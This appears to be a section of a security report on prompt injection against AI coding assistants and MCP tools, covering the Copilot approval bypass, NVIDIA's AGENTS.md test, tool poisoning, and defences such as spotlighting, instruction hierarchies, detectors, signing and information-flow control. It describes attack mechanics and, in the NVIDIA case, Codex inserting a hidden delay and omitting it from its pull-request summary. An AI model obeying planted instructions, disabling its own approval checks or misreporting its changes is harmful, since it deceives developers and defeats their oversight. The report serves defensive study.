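Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* describes a flaw that let GitHub Copilot bypass its own approvals. Copilot could change project files without asking the developer, including a settings file that controlled when it had to ask. An attacker could plant instructions in a project's source code that got Copilot to turn approvals off, after which it could run any command. A Chinese record of the flaw, GCVE's *Microsoft GitHub Copilot远程代码执行漏洞*, calls the resulting state "YOLO mode".

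The flaw became public on 12 August 2025, with a severity of 7.8 out of 10. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), it affected Visual Studio 2022 from version 17.14.0 until the fix in 17.14.12. The record's assessment lists no known exploitation.

The product treated editing a file as less dangerous than running a command. This is usually reasonable, but not when another program acts on the file's contents. Build scripts and startup files raise the same problem, because a command added to one can run later.

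Claude Code had a related weakness that didn't require the model to follow an instruction. A copied repository could contain a settings file with a command for Claude Code to run automatically. Claude Code ran the command at startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic now delays loading such settings until the developer has answered.

VS Code can ask for approval before an assistant edits sensitive files, but Microsoft warns that commands and other tools may still change them and that automatic approval can bypass the check. Keeping the settings where the assistant has no write permission is safer.

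### An instruction file written by a dependency

*Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test by NVIDIA's security researchers, in which a small project that printed "Hello, World!" used a malicious software library made for the test. A developer asked Codex to change the greeting. When the library ran, it checked whether it was inside a Codex environment and, if so, created an AGENTS.md file containing instructions for Codex.

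Codex followed the file. It added a five-minute delay to the program, left the greeting unchanged, and added a comment telling AI tools not to mention the delay in summaries. The pull request's summary matched the developer's request and didn't mention the delay. Codex had no internet access during the test, but this didn't prevent the harm, which was in the code it delivered.

In August 2025, OpenAI replied that the attack doesn't significantly increase the risk already posed by a compromised dependency, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA called this "a fair assessment". That seems fair for the test as built, since the library could already run code and could probably have added the delay to the program itself.

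The argument is weaker when a library runs with few permissions but the assistant can open pull requests or use company credentials, because the instruction file then gives the attacker access to those powers. The file also makes the attacker's change look like the assistant's own work, with a summary that reviewers are inclined to trust.

An attacker may not need a malicious library. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports research by the security company Novee on attacks that begin with a single GitHub issue. In OpenAI's repository, a writable AGENTS.md file could carry an attacker's instructions from one stage of an automated workflow to the next. An attacker who can only post an issue has no code running beforehand, so OpenAI's reply to NVIDIA doesn't cover this case. OpenAI has since separated the stages of its workflow and documented the file as an untrusted input.

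### How one retrieval can affect later sessions

Changes that an assistant makes to project instruction files, settings and memory notes persist after the session ends. Anthropic warns that an injection in any of these is loaded again each time the agent starts. The attacker then no longer needs the forged page to appear in a search.

Suppose, for illustration, that a forged page reaches the context window in 1% of sessions, the model follows its instructions 10% of the time, and the program executes half of the resulting requests. The chance of an unwanted action is then 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.0005 per session, or about 1% over 20 sessions.

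If one of these actions copies the attacker's instructions into the project's instruction file, the first factor rises to 1, because every later session loads that file. The chance of an action is then 0.10 × 0.50 = 5% per session, and the chance of at least one further action in 20 sessions is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Treating the sessions as independent probably makes this estimate too high. Keeping the second factor at 10% may make it too low, because a model may well follow an instruction file more readily than a web page.

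Stopping the assistant doesn't undo what it has already done. Version control helps if it tracks the altered file. In NVIDIA's test it didn't, so a reviewer of the pull request could find the delay in the code but not the file that caused it.

Starting each task in a fresh environment removes such leftovers. Codex did this in NVIDIA's test, but the malicious library was still one of the project's dependencies and could write the file again. An attacker with a session on the developer's own machine, as in 0DIN's demonstration, can also add a login key or a scheduled job, which would survive even if the developer deleted the project.

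### What the limits cost

Sandboxes can reduce interruptions, because the program has less need to ask about actions that can't reach anything important. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. The remaining prompts should then get more attention, but *Approve What, Exactly?* points out that having fewer prompts helps only if the important ones remain.

The main drawbacks of sandboxing are maintenance and lost function. Anthropic describes it as safe but laborious, since each new capability needs configuring and any task that requires network or host access breaks the isolation. Anthropic's Cowork assistant originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, so users couldn't use it at all when the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the assistant's main loop outside and kept code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because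 some of them needed to work with other programs on the computer. The isolation also prevented companies' security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine.

Automatic review restricts the assistant less. In Anthropic's evaluation, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, and the assistant can usually find another way to proceed after a block.

The trade-off is hardest in cases like the charting library upgrade. The assistant can't install the new version without network access, but if the developer allows access to the package registry, the assistant can also install an attacker's package that a forged upgrade guide recommends. A sandbox may contain what that package does on the developer's machine, but it won't protect the company's customers if the package becomes part of the finished product.

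## Marking retrieved text so that the model can tell it apart

Sandboxes and approval prompts take effect after a model has accepted a forged step. Provenance tags, which are labels that show where a piece of text came from, are meant to lower the chance that the model follows the step at all, the second factor in the formula. This defence relies on the model to act on the tags. In a different design, software outside the model enforces the origin labels.

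### Spotlighting

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe a family of tags that need no new training. The program alters retrieved text before the model receives it. The system prompt explains the alteration and tells the model not to obey anything in the altered text. The researchers, at Microsoft, tested three forms, shown here on the harmless sentence "The function has moved.":

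| Form | What the program does | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | Puts a marker before and after the text | `<<The function has moved.>>` |
| Datamarking | Replaces each space with a marker | `The^function^has^moved.` |
| Encoding | Rewrites the text in another code, here base64 | `VGhlIGZ1bmN0aW9uIGhhcyBtb3ZlZC4=` |

Delimiters mark only the start and end of a passage, so on a long page a planted instruction may be thousands of words from the nearest one. Datamarking puts a marker at every word. Encoding makes the whole passage look unlike anything a developer would type, but a capable model can still read it.

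Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 test documents, each containing an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised these documents without a defence, the attack succeeded 50–60% of the time. A plain warning in the system prompt made almost no difference. Delimiters roughly halved the rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents instead, the rate was 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

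Datamarking didn't lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four language benchmarks, but encoding lowered them sharply. GPT-4 could handle encoded text on most tasks. The researchers therefore recommend encoding for the most capable models and datamarking for the rest. They advise against delimiters, because an attacker who learns the markers can put them in a page. Choosing a new random marker for every call makes guessing impractical. Five characters drawn from a set of 20 give 20⁵ = 3.2 million possible markers.

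Datamarking and encoding, the two stronger forms of marking, are both harder to use in coding assistants. Hines and colleagues warn that datamarking may not work for inputs such as code. In Python, for example, the spaces at the start of a line determine which block it belongs to. Encoding preserves the spaces, but the model then has to decode every character correctly, because one wrong letter in a module name can break an import. The researchers occasionally saw decoding mistakes.

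The keyword attack was also among the easiest attacks to recognise, since no summary calls for a one-word reply. Results against it are weak evidence of how a model would handle a forged upgrade guide with one extra installation step.

Google's researchers later tried the method on emails, inserting a marker every eight characters. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of known attack phrases, which made the model less likely to react to them. If so, the model may have learned little from the markers about where the text came from. Hines and colleagues had acknowledged that they didn't clearly understand why spotlighting worked.

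### Message roles and the instruction hierarchy

Coding assistants already apply another kind of tag by surrounding each tool result with special tokens. How the model uses these tokens depends on its training.

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, proposes ranking messages by source, with system messages at the top, followed by user messages, model outputs and, at the bottom, tool outputs. Under this scheme, a model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones and ignore it otherwise. The model should refuse only if it has no other way to proceed.

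The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones and on others that conflict with them. For instructions that fit, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different levels. The model learned to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For instructions that conflict, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. To produce examples with search results, the researchers trained a second model to plant instructions that would confuse the first. The correct answer was the one the first model would have given without the planted instructions.

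Resistance improved by up to 63% on the kinds of attack covered in training, with the largest gain on attempts to extract the system prompt. It improved by up to 34% on kinds the researchers had left out of training, which included jailbreaks and instructions from tools other than a browser. Neither figure is a reliable guide to how well the model resisted forged search results.

In a more useful comparison, the trained model did far better than a model that simply had the ranking written out in its system prompt. But training made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests in two sets of tests designed to provoke such refusals.

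Wallace and colleagues recognise that a web page can contain an acceptable instruction, such as a link that invites the reader to click for a basketball score. However, they trained the model to ignore every instruction in browsing or tool results, and left a more selective rule for later. This simplification matters more for a coding assistant, because developers often want it to follow the steps in genuine documentation.

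Training models to respect roles is now normal. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), providers do this deliberately, and ordinary training data reinforces it because it contains many conversations in which the model obeys the system message. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking of roles to five levels and penalises serious violations more heavily. It reports that earlier published methods had at most three or four levels. Extra levels help a model rank parties that have some authority, but they don't help it choose between two sentences on the same web page.

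### Training that separates prompt from data

Two other methods, StruQ and SecAlign, give the model a simpler rule. The program divides the input into a prompt, which contains the task, and data, which contains everything the model should work on. It marks the boundary with reserved tokens and removes any copies of them from the data.

StruQ then trains the model on examples in which the data contains a planted instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign gives the model two answers to each example, one that does the task and one that obeys the planted instruction, and trains it to prefer the first.

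Maloyan and Namiot report in their survey that the attack success rate against StruQ is below 2%, and that SecAlign reduced the rate from 96% to 2%. These figures are second-hand, and Maloyan and Namiot misreport at least one other result, so the figures are best treated as approximate.

For a coding assistant, this rule has the same drawback as ignoring every instruction in tool results. The program could move an upgrade guide into the prompt so that the model would follow it, but then the model would also give a forged guide the developer's authority.

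### What adaptive attacks did to these defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against adaptive attacks. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

For spotlighting and a version of SecAlign built on Meta's Llama model, the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks such as handling messages and travel bookings:

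| Model | Defence | Success of a fixed attack | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 35% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign training | 5% | 96% |

SecAlign stopped most of the fixed attacks on Llama but almost none of the adaptive ones. In a separate test, StruQ failed in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried.

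These percentages are the share of scenarios in which at least one of up to 800 attempts succeeded, not the chance that one forged page succeeds. Many scenarios took far fewer attempts. When attacks on Gemini with spotlighting succeeded, the median number needed was 14. Someone who publishes a forged page gets little feedback from victims, but can practise beforehand on a copy of the same assistant.

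The spotlighting result is also narrower than the name suggests. Nasr and colleagues say the version they tested uses special delimiters, the form Hines and colleagues had advised against, so the test doesn't directly measure datamarking or encoding.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompting add no robustness. This seems too strong for GPT-5 Mini, where spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. The test used a subset of 80 scenarios, so the drop is unlikely to be due to which scenarios were chosen, although repeated runs of the same attack can give quite different results. They also expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini more often. Any benefit from spotlighting isn't consistent, either. In a contest where people wrote attacks for one scenario, attempts succeeded more often with spotlighting than without it for four of six models, and less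 often for the other two.

A tag on retrieved text can do well in one test and badly in the next if the mix of forged instructions changes. Suppose the tag reduces the chance that a model follows an instruction unrelated to its task from 10% to 1%, but reduces the chance that it follows one that fits the task only from 10% to 8%. If 80% of forged pages contain unrelated instructions and the rest contain ones that fit the task, the model's average rate of following them falls from 10% to 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 8% = 2.4%. Once attackers notice and write only instructions that fit the task, the rate rises to 8%.

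The low rates for 2026 models such as Claude Opus 5 don't refute the 2025 results, since the attacks used to test those models had been selected or adapted against other models. The 2025 results also don't show that newer models would do as badly.

### Why a model may disregard a correct tag

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) suggests that a model might resist a planted command either because it recognises the text as tool output or because the command resembles attacks it saw in training. Recognising tool output should also protect the model against new attacks, which may not resemble those in training.

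To find out what models recognise, the researchers built "role probes", simple classifiers that estimate a text's role from the model's internal activity. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text inside five different role tags, so that only the tag varied. Then they applied them to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The conversation included a passage of the model's own reasoning:

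| Tags around the conversation | Average probability that the passage is the model's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct tags | 85% |
| No tags | 83% |
| User tags around everything | 85% |

The wrong tags made no difference, because the passage still sounded like reasoning. A similar effect occurred when text that sounded like a user's message appeared inside tool tags.

They also asked an agent with command-line access to summarise a web page that contained a planted command to upload a private file. A fake user command on the page succeeded in 0–2% of attempts for most models and in 26% for gpt-oss-20b. When the page also contained text in the style of the model's own reasoning, success rose to 56–70%. In a related test, rewriting such text in a different style while keeping the same argument cut success from 61% to 10%. This is better evidence that style affects what models do than the probes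 provide, because the researchers changed the style and observed the outcome.

Ye and colleagues go further and say the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model. The low success of the plain fake command leaves room to doubt this. They attribute the low success to memorised attack patterns, but the correct tool tag may also have helped the model resist the command.

Forged documentation may work without role confusion, since it resembles the text that tool results normally contain. A model could correctly identify the text as a tool result and still carry out a malicious step because the step looks like part of the guide.

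### What an accurate tag leaves out

Suppose an attacker adds a fourth step to the three genuine ones in the charting library's upgrade guide. The program correctly tags all four as web content. The model can't finish the upgrade if it disregards everything with that tag, but following the whole guide means running the attacker's step. To separate the steps, the model needs information about who wrote each one or what each one does.

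A single tag on a tool result also can't distinguish between text from different authors within it. In the Sentry case, one result contained both the server's own headings and a stranger's error report. A tag naming Sentry's server as the source would have been accurate for the whole result, but it would have made the stranger's text seem as credible as Sentry's own. Sentry could tag the submitted fields separately, but that would only help if the assistant kept those tags and the model had learned to use them.

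Tags can also disappear when the model's summary replaces older parts of a conversation. Unless the program carries the tag over to the summary, a claim from a forged page may then appear in the model's own words with nothing to show its source.

Training a model to respect tags makes a wrong tag more dangerous. *When Context Gets Root* points out that this training leads the model to give more influence to text with a privileged label. If a malicious library writes an AGENTS.md file and the program loads it as a project instruction, a well-trained model may follow the file more faithfully than a poorly trained one.

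Muncaster writes that in Tenet's tests of forged Sentry reports, assistants ran the attacker's code even when prompted to ignore untrusted data. He doesn't give the prompt's wording or a separate success rate for these attempts, so it's unclear how much the warning helped. The warning also didn't tag the untrusted text, so the model had to identify it unaided, and the forged report looked like Sentry's own advice. Still, the result agrees with the earlier finding that a plain warning barely changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's behaviour.

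In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) group spotlighting, the instruction hierarchy and training like StruQ's together because all three rely on the model to distinguish instructions from data. Their system instead checks each tool call in software before it runs.

### Detectors and false alarms

A detector judges the text itself, so in principle it could flag one bad step in a good guide. It is usually a separate, smaller model that screens retrieved text before the main model receives it. If it flags something, the program withholds the text. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors on AgentDojo. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model:

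| Detector | Tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |

PIGuard gave the best protection, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it. Protect AI's detector reduced task completion just as much and protected less. It also mistook some of the private data that attackers were after for attacks and removed it. Nasr and colleagues say all the detectors substantially reduced the agent's usefulness, but with PromptGuard the reduction was only two percentage points. PromptGuard also stopped very few attacks, so it may have flagged very little.

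False alarms could be more common on technical documentation than on office messages because documentation contains many legitimate commands, but there is little direct evidence. GPT-4o raised no false alarms on the harmless files in the README study by Kao and colleagues. If there were only ten such files, though, a model with a true false-alarm rate of 26% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none.

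A detector with a low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms when forged results are rare. Suppose one result in 1,000 is forged, and a detector catches 90% of forged results and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. Out of 10,000 results, it catches 9 of the 10 forged ones and flags about 100 of the 9,990 genuine ones, so more than nine in ten alarms are false. Developers who have to review the flagged results will probably start approving them by habit, as many already do with permission prompts.

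A language model can also serve as the detector. Maloyan and Namiot report false-alarm and miss rates below 1% for one such system, PromptArmor, but add that few tests have used adaptive attacks. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1% and the other invented figures stayed the same, about half the alarms would be real.

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. Results from the Opus 5 coding test suggest that Anthropic's filters can also add some protection to a model that is already resistant. But withholding a genuine result creates a security risk. If a detector blocks the charting library's real upgrade guide, the assistant still has an import to fix, and the next result it reads may be the forged page.

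## Verifying where a result came from

A detector judges the wording of a retrieved text. Source verification checks whether the text comes from the party it claims to come from and whether anyone altered it on the way. People may call a source "verified" after answering any one of four questions. For the charting library's upgrade guide, these would be:

1. Did the documentation server send this text?
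2. Did anyone alter it between the server and the assistant?
3. Who wrote this passage?
4. Is the advice sound?

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A page can arrive unaltered from the genuine server and still contain a stranger's comment. A passage from the right author can also be harmful. The instruction to delete a project's code, mentioned earlier, came from the library's real maintainer.

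### What each mechanism checks

With an encrypted HTTPS connection, the assistant's program can check that the server controls its domain name and detect any change made to the result on the way. HTTPS doesn't protect against text that a stranger stored on the server beforehand. An attacker can also get a valid certificate for a similar domain name.

A digital signature stays with a text when other people copy or store it. The publisher computes it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. The signature therefore helps with the third question if the reader has the right public key, although the signer may not have written every word.

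A documentation service can ask whoever registers a library to prove that they own it. A common method is to have them place a code in the library's repository, which requires write access. This stops a stranger from claiming the real charting library, but not from registering their own library under a similar name. The researchers who registered unclaimed package names they found in llms.txt files would also have passed this check, because they had become the real owners.

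A team can pin documentation by saving one version and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. The assistant then reads only text that matches the hash. Pinning keeps out later forgeries, but also later corrections, and it preserves any forgery already in the saved version. It suits a library's reference manual better than error reports, which are useful only when they are new.

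Allowlists restrict the assistant to approved domains or servers. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a registry in which only trusted administrators can add MCP servers, and each server has a trust score that is updated as conditions change. An allowlist is much less selective for a site where many people write. Approving a code host, for instance, lets in every issue that a stranger posts there.

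Comparing independent sources is the only one of these mechanisms directly relevant to the fourth question. Suppose 2% of the results on some subject are forged, and the assistant requires two results to agree. If the two are independent, both are forged in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of cases. If half the time the second result is a copy of the first, the figure rises to 0.02 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02), or about 1%. Attackers can publish the copies themselves, as in the PoisonedRAG experiments.

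An assistant can test some retrieved advice without a second source. If a result says that a charting function has moved, the assistant can look for it in the installed copy of the library. Advice to install a new package is harder to test, because running the package may itself do the damage.

### The mechanisms against particular threats

The entries below follow from how each mechanism works, not from tests. "Pinned version" covers both documentation and the code of an MCP server.

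| Threat | Encrypted transport | Signed tool definitions | Proof of ownership | Pinned version | Allowlist | Comparison of sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonated server | Yes, at a known address | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Lookalike library name | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes, if it lists libraries | Partly |
| Tool changed after approval | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
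| Compromised maintainer account | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Authentic service that accepts anyone's text | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Hidden text on a genuine page | No | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |

Only the first two rows have an outright "yes" entry, where the attacker pretends to be someone else or relies on a mistaken name. In the other rows, the text or tool comes through the real channel.

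Signing helps with a compromised account only if the maintainer keeps the signing key where an attacker who controls the account can't reach it. Pinning a version delays the harm until the team updates. Pinning also works against a tool that is changed after approval if the developer runs the server's code locally, but the operator of a remote server can change the code without the developer's involvement.

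### What checking the author could have changed

In the Context7 and Sentry cases, the attacker's text came from the real server. Encrypted transport, server signatures and an allowlist of servers would all have let it through. Tenet Security similarly points out that every step of its Sentry attack was authorized.

Verifying the individual author could have helped more with Context7. Proof of ownership would have exposed the attacker's entry if it claimed to be an existing library. An entry for a separate library with a similar name would have passed the check, though showing developers who owned it might have helped them avoid it.

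Backslash Security, a company that also looked for ways to abuse Context7, points out that the service carries a disclaimer that its projects are community-contributed and that their accuracy and security are not guaranteed. This is fair warning to developers who read it, but it doesn't help them choose between two entries for what seems to be the same library. Marking the entries whose owners have proved they control the repository would help.

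Knowing the author would also make it possible to limit what the assistant accepts from them. The charting library's maintainers are the best authority on its import paths, but they have no special authority over which files on a developer's machine should be deleted. Proof that they own the library could therefore justify using their import instructions while rejecting a cleanup step from them. Telling the two kinds of advice apart would still require a separate check.

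The Sentry case leaves less to check because a report from a stranger's browser usually has no known author. A company's own servers, however, can keep a key secret and use it to sign their reports. The assistant could then give unsigned reports less weight or refuse to act on them.

Trusting only signed reports would have two drawbacks. The team would miss bugs that occur only in visitors' browsers, because those appear only in unsigned reports. A signed report could also contain a stranger's text, since a server that fails on a malformed request may record the request word for word. The signature would correctly identify the company's server as the sender, even though a visitor wrote the dangerous sentence.

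### Poisoned tool descriptions

Signing is most useful for tool definitions, which have an identifiable publisher, change rarely and stay the same for every query. The text a tool returns often has several authors and may differ each time.

In tool-description poisoning, an attacker puts instructions for the model into the text that explains what a tool does. The model may follow them even if the task doesn't require that tool. Wang and colleagues describe a malicious project, disclosed by the security company Invariant Labs, in which a tool appeared to supply daily trivia. After a modification, the tool got assistants to send the user's WhatsApp chat history to the attacker's phone number. Changing a tool in this way after people have come to trust it is known as a rug pull. Felendler and colleagues cite a study that demonstrated tool poisoning across 45 live MCP servers.

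A malicious server can also offer a tool with the same name as a genuine one, which Wang and colleagues call tool shadowing. The Model Context Protocol requires a tool's name to be unique only within its own server. Two servers can also have the same name, so a client should not use server names to tell tools apart. It could instead prefix each tool's name with an identifier for its server.

### Signed and versioned definitions

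Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose an extension to MCP called the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. It works as follows:

1. The provider signs a definition containing the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version and required permissions.
2. The client checks the signature with the provider's public key and rejects the definition if it doesn't match.
3. If the tool is new to the developer, the client asks for approval.
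4. If the developer approved it earlier, the client compares the version and the hash with those it stored. It asks again if the version is newer, or if the content has changed under the same version number.
5. The client stores the approved version, hash and permissions for the next comparison.

ETDI works well against impostors. In one of the paper's examples, a malicious document scanner copies the name, description and claimed provider of a genuine one. Without signatures, the two look identical, and a program that removes duplicates might keep the wrong one. With ETDI, the malicious scanner's maker can't produce the genuine provider's signature without that provider's private key.

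ETDI protects less against a malicious provider. Bhatt and colleagues use "tool poisoning" mainly to mean impersonation, whereas many other researchers use it to mean instructions hidden in a tool's description. An attacker can validly sign such a description with their own key. If the client accepts that key, the defence depends on the developer noticing the problem at step 3 or 4. This probably offers little protection, because developers have a poor record with approval prompts.

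It also doesn't detect every change in a tool's behavior. In another of the paper's examples, the provider of a wallpaper tool later changes its server code to upload the user's financial documents. To catch changes like this, a definition can include a hash of the tool's API contract, the formal description of the requests its backend accepts. But the provider could add the upload without changing that contract, and the definition, hash and signature would all remain valid. Strict permissions could still stop the tool from reading the documents.

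Bhatt and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that ETDI effectively mitigates rug pulls. ETDI catches changes to the signed definition but misses changes in behaviour that don't appear there. Their prototype is meant to show that the design is feasible, but they support their security argument with analysis, not attack tests.

Signed definitions also require providers to protect their keys and developers to approve each update, and the checks can add delay. The scheme becomes much more useful once many tools and clients support it. An optional version uses OAuth, a standard for granting limited access, so that an identity provider can vouch for tools and revoke its approval.

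Authentication software can itself have flaws. Shen and colleagues describe a critical one in mcp-remote, a program that connects clients to remote servers. A malicious server could run commands on the developer's machine by supplying a crafted address during OAuth set-up. The flaw affected hundreds of thousands of developer environments. Even if ETDI worked perfectly, its signature would cover only the tool's definition, so a tool with a valid signature could still return a forged error report.

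### Seven products tested against poisoned descriptions

For *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) tested seven products in November 2025. They connected each one to a malicious MCP server on a local machine and made a harmless request, such as adding two numbers. Then they watched what each product did and which warnings appeared.

Huang and colleagues built four malicious tools. The first tool's description contained instructions to put the contents of sensitive files in an extra parameter. The second tool was presented as having priority over other tools so that it could log their use. The third tool's description contained instructions to produce a link with misleading text, and the fourth's contained instructions to download and run a script. The researchers rated each attack as safe if the product prevented it, partial if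 it went ahead with warnings or limits, and unsafe if it went through undetected.

| Product | Checks tool descriptions | Shows parameters to the user | Detects injection | Warns of risks | Attacks rated safe / partial / unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | No | Partly | Through the model | Yes | 3 / 1 / 0 |
| Claude Code | No | Partly | No | Partly | 3 / 1 / 0 |
| Cursor | No | Little | No | No | 0 / 0 / 4 |
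| Cline | Partly | Fully | By known patterns | Yes | 3 / 0 / 1 |
| Continue | No | Partly | No | Partly | 3 / 1 / 0 |
| Gemini CLI | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | 3 / 1 / 0 |
| Langflow | No | Little | No | Partly | 1 / 3 / 0 |

Cline was the only product with full logs of tool use. Huang and colleagues also rated sandboxing, but they relied on documentation because they lacked time to test it.

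Of the 28 attacks, 16 were rated safe, 7 partial and 5 unsafe. The checks don't explain these outcomes very well. Claude Code and Continue neither checked descriptions nor detected injection, yet each prevented three attacks. Both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, as did Claude Desktop and, in at least some of its tests, Cline. The model's own refusals may have prevented many of the attacks. Cursor ran on several models in its default setting, so the models it chose may partly explain its poor results.

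Huang and colleagues name Claude Desktop and Cline as the most secure products. Cline's ratings aren't clearly better than those of Claude Code, Continue or Gemini CLI, which had no unsafe results. But Claude Code and Gemini CLI each earned one of their safe ratings because a terminal couldn't show the misleading link, which is little evidence of resistance to injection. The unsafe ratings for running a script are also weak evidence about descriptions, because Cursor and Cline ran it when explicitly told to.

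The paper gives one rating for each product and attack, not a success rate over many attempts, and the products have since changed. Its results are therefore better evidence that the products' checks differed widely than that one product is safer than another today.

None of the six security features in the study checked who had published a server. The researchers had added the malicious server to each product's settings themselves, so encrypted transport would only have confirmed that the product was connected to that server. An allowlist of approved publishers could have blocked the server before the model read the description. Huang and colleagues therefore advise organisations to make sure their servers come from trusted publishers.

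### What MCP requires

The July 2026 version of MCP doesn't require checking who wrote a tool result. It does require clients to treat annotations, which are optional statements about a tool's behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but the specification for tools doesn't set out how a client should decide which servers to trust. The fields it lists for a tool definition include no signature, hash or version, and a server may change its list of tools over time.

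A post by Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four yes-or-no annotations for tools, including whether a tool only reads data and whether it can destroy anything. If a server leaves these out, the client should assume that the tool can change things, possibly destructively. But the annotations are only hints, and a malicious server can describe a destructive tool as read-only.

Servers "must" sanitize what their tools return, while clients "should" validate results before passing them to the model. The stricter duty therefore falls on the server, which may itself be malicious. Developers of a legitimate server also have to work out what sanitizing means for their own data.

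A server can declare an output format for its results, and clients should check results against it. In one of the specification's examples, a weather tool returns the temperature as a number and the conditions as text. The number field can't hold an instruction, but the text field could hold one and still match the format. Most documentation has to go in text fields, so a format check does little to keep instructions out of it.

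Results can carry notes about their intended audience, priority and modification time, but the specification lists none that identifies the author. A proposal for trust and sensitivity annotations is still a draft, and its working group hasn't decided whether results should carry further annotations. Without a standard, one server might mark a stranger's text in a way that another company's assistant doesn't recognise.

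According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), the new version of MCP strengthens authorization, which governs who may use a server and what they may do there. That protects a company's error reports from unauthorized readers, but an authorized assistant can still receive a report that a stranger wrote. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the release as moving critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

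### The case for verification

Verification is worthwhile despite these limits. If anyone can claim any library, an attacker who wants to forge the documentation of 100 popular libraries needs only 100 free registrations. If the service requires proof of ownership, the attacker has to break into 100 maintainers' accounts or hope that developers look up the wrong names. This requirement lowers P(retrieved) in the report's formula, whichever model the assistant runs on.

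Verification also makes it easier to hold someone responsible. Verifying the sender of the forged error report at Nutrient, for example, would have shown who was behind it. An operator who knows the author can also look for other harmful text from the same person. Accountability is weaker when accounts are free and anonymous, since an attacker can open a new one after every ban.

If a signing key is compromised, the provider can revoke it, and clients can then reject everything signed with it. An operator who knows which account wrote a harmful passage can remove that account's other entries and, if the service keeps logs, warn the developers whose assistants retrieved them. This works best if clients check for withdrawals regularly, because an assistant that reads pinned documentation may otherwise keep using a page long after its publisher has withdrawn it.

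## Enforcing origin labels outside the model

Signatures and ownership checks can establish where a text came from, but they only protect users if something acts on the result. If the origin is only passed to the model as a tag, the model may ignore it. In data-flow tracking, also called information-flow control or taint tracking, ordinary software enforces the labels instead of the model. It labels each piece of data by origin, carries the label over to everything derived from that data, and blocks tool calls that depend too much on untrusted text.

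### How labels combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the basic scheme. An integrity label records whether the program trusts a piece of data. The simplest version has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). The developer's request is normally T, and a web page is U. Anything new that a model or tool produces gets the least trusted label among its inputs:

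**T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U**

The symbol ⊔ stands for combining two labels. The context window also has a label, which covers everything in it, so adding a single web page makes the whole context U. Every tool call the model requests afterwards is also U, because the software treats each one as influenced by the page without checking whether it was.

Before each call, the program compares the labels with a policy. For a tool f with arguments a₁ to aₙ:

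**permit f(a₁, …, aₙ) only if label(decision) ⊑ required(f) and label(aᵢ) ⊑ required(aᵢ) for every i**

⊑ means "at least as trusted as", and label(decision) is the label of the context in which the model requested the call. A policy for web search might accept U throughout, while one for sending messages might require T for the decision and the recipient but accept U for the text.

Confidentiality labels work similarly but record who may read the data. If Ana and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Chloe may read another, only Ben may read a text derived from both. A policy can require every recipient of outgoing data to be an allowed reader. A forged page could still influence the model, but the policy would block an upload of the developer's keys to a stranger even if the model requested it.

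### A package name from a documentation page

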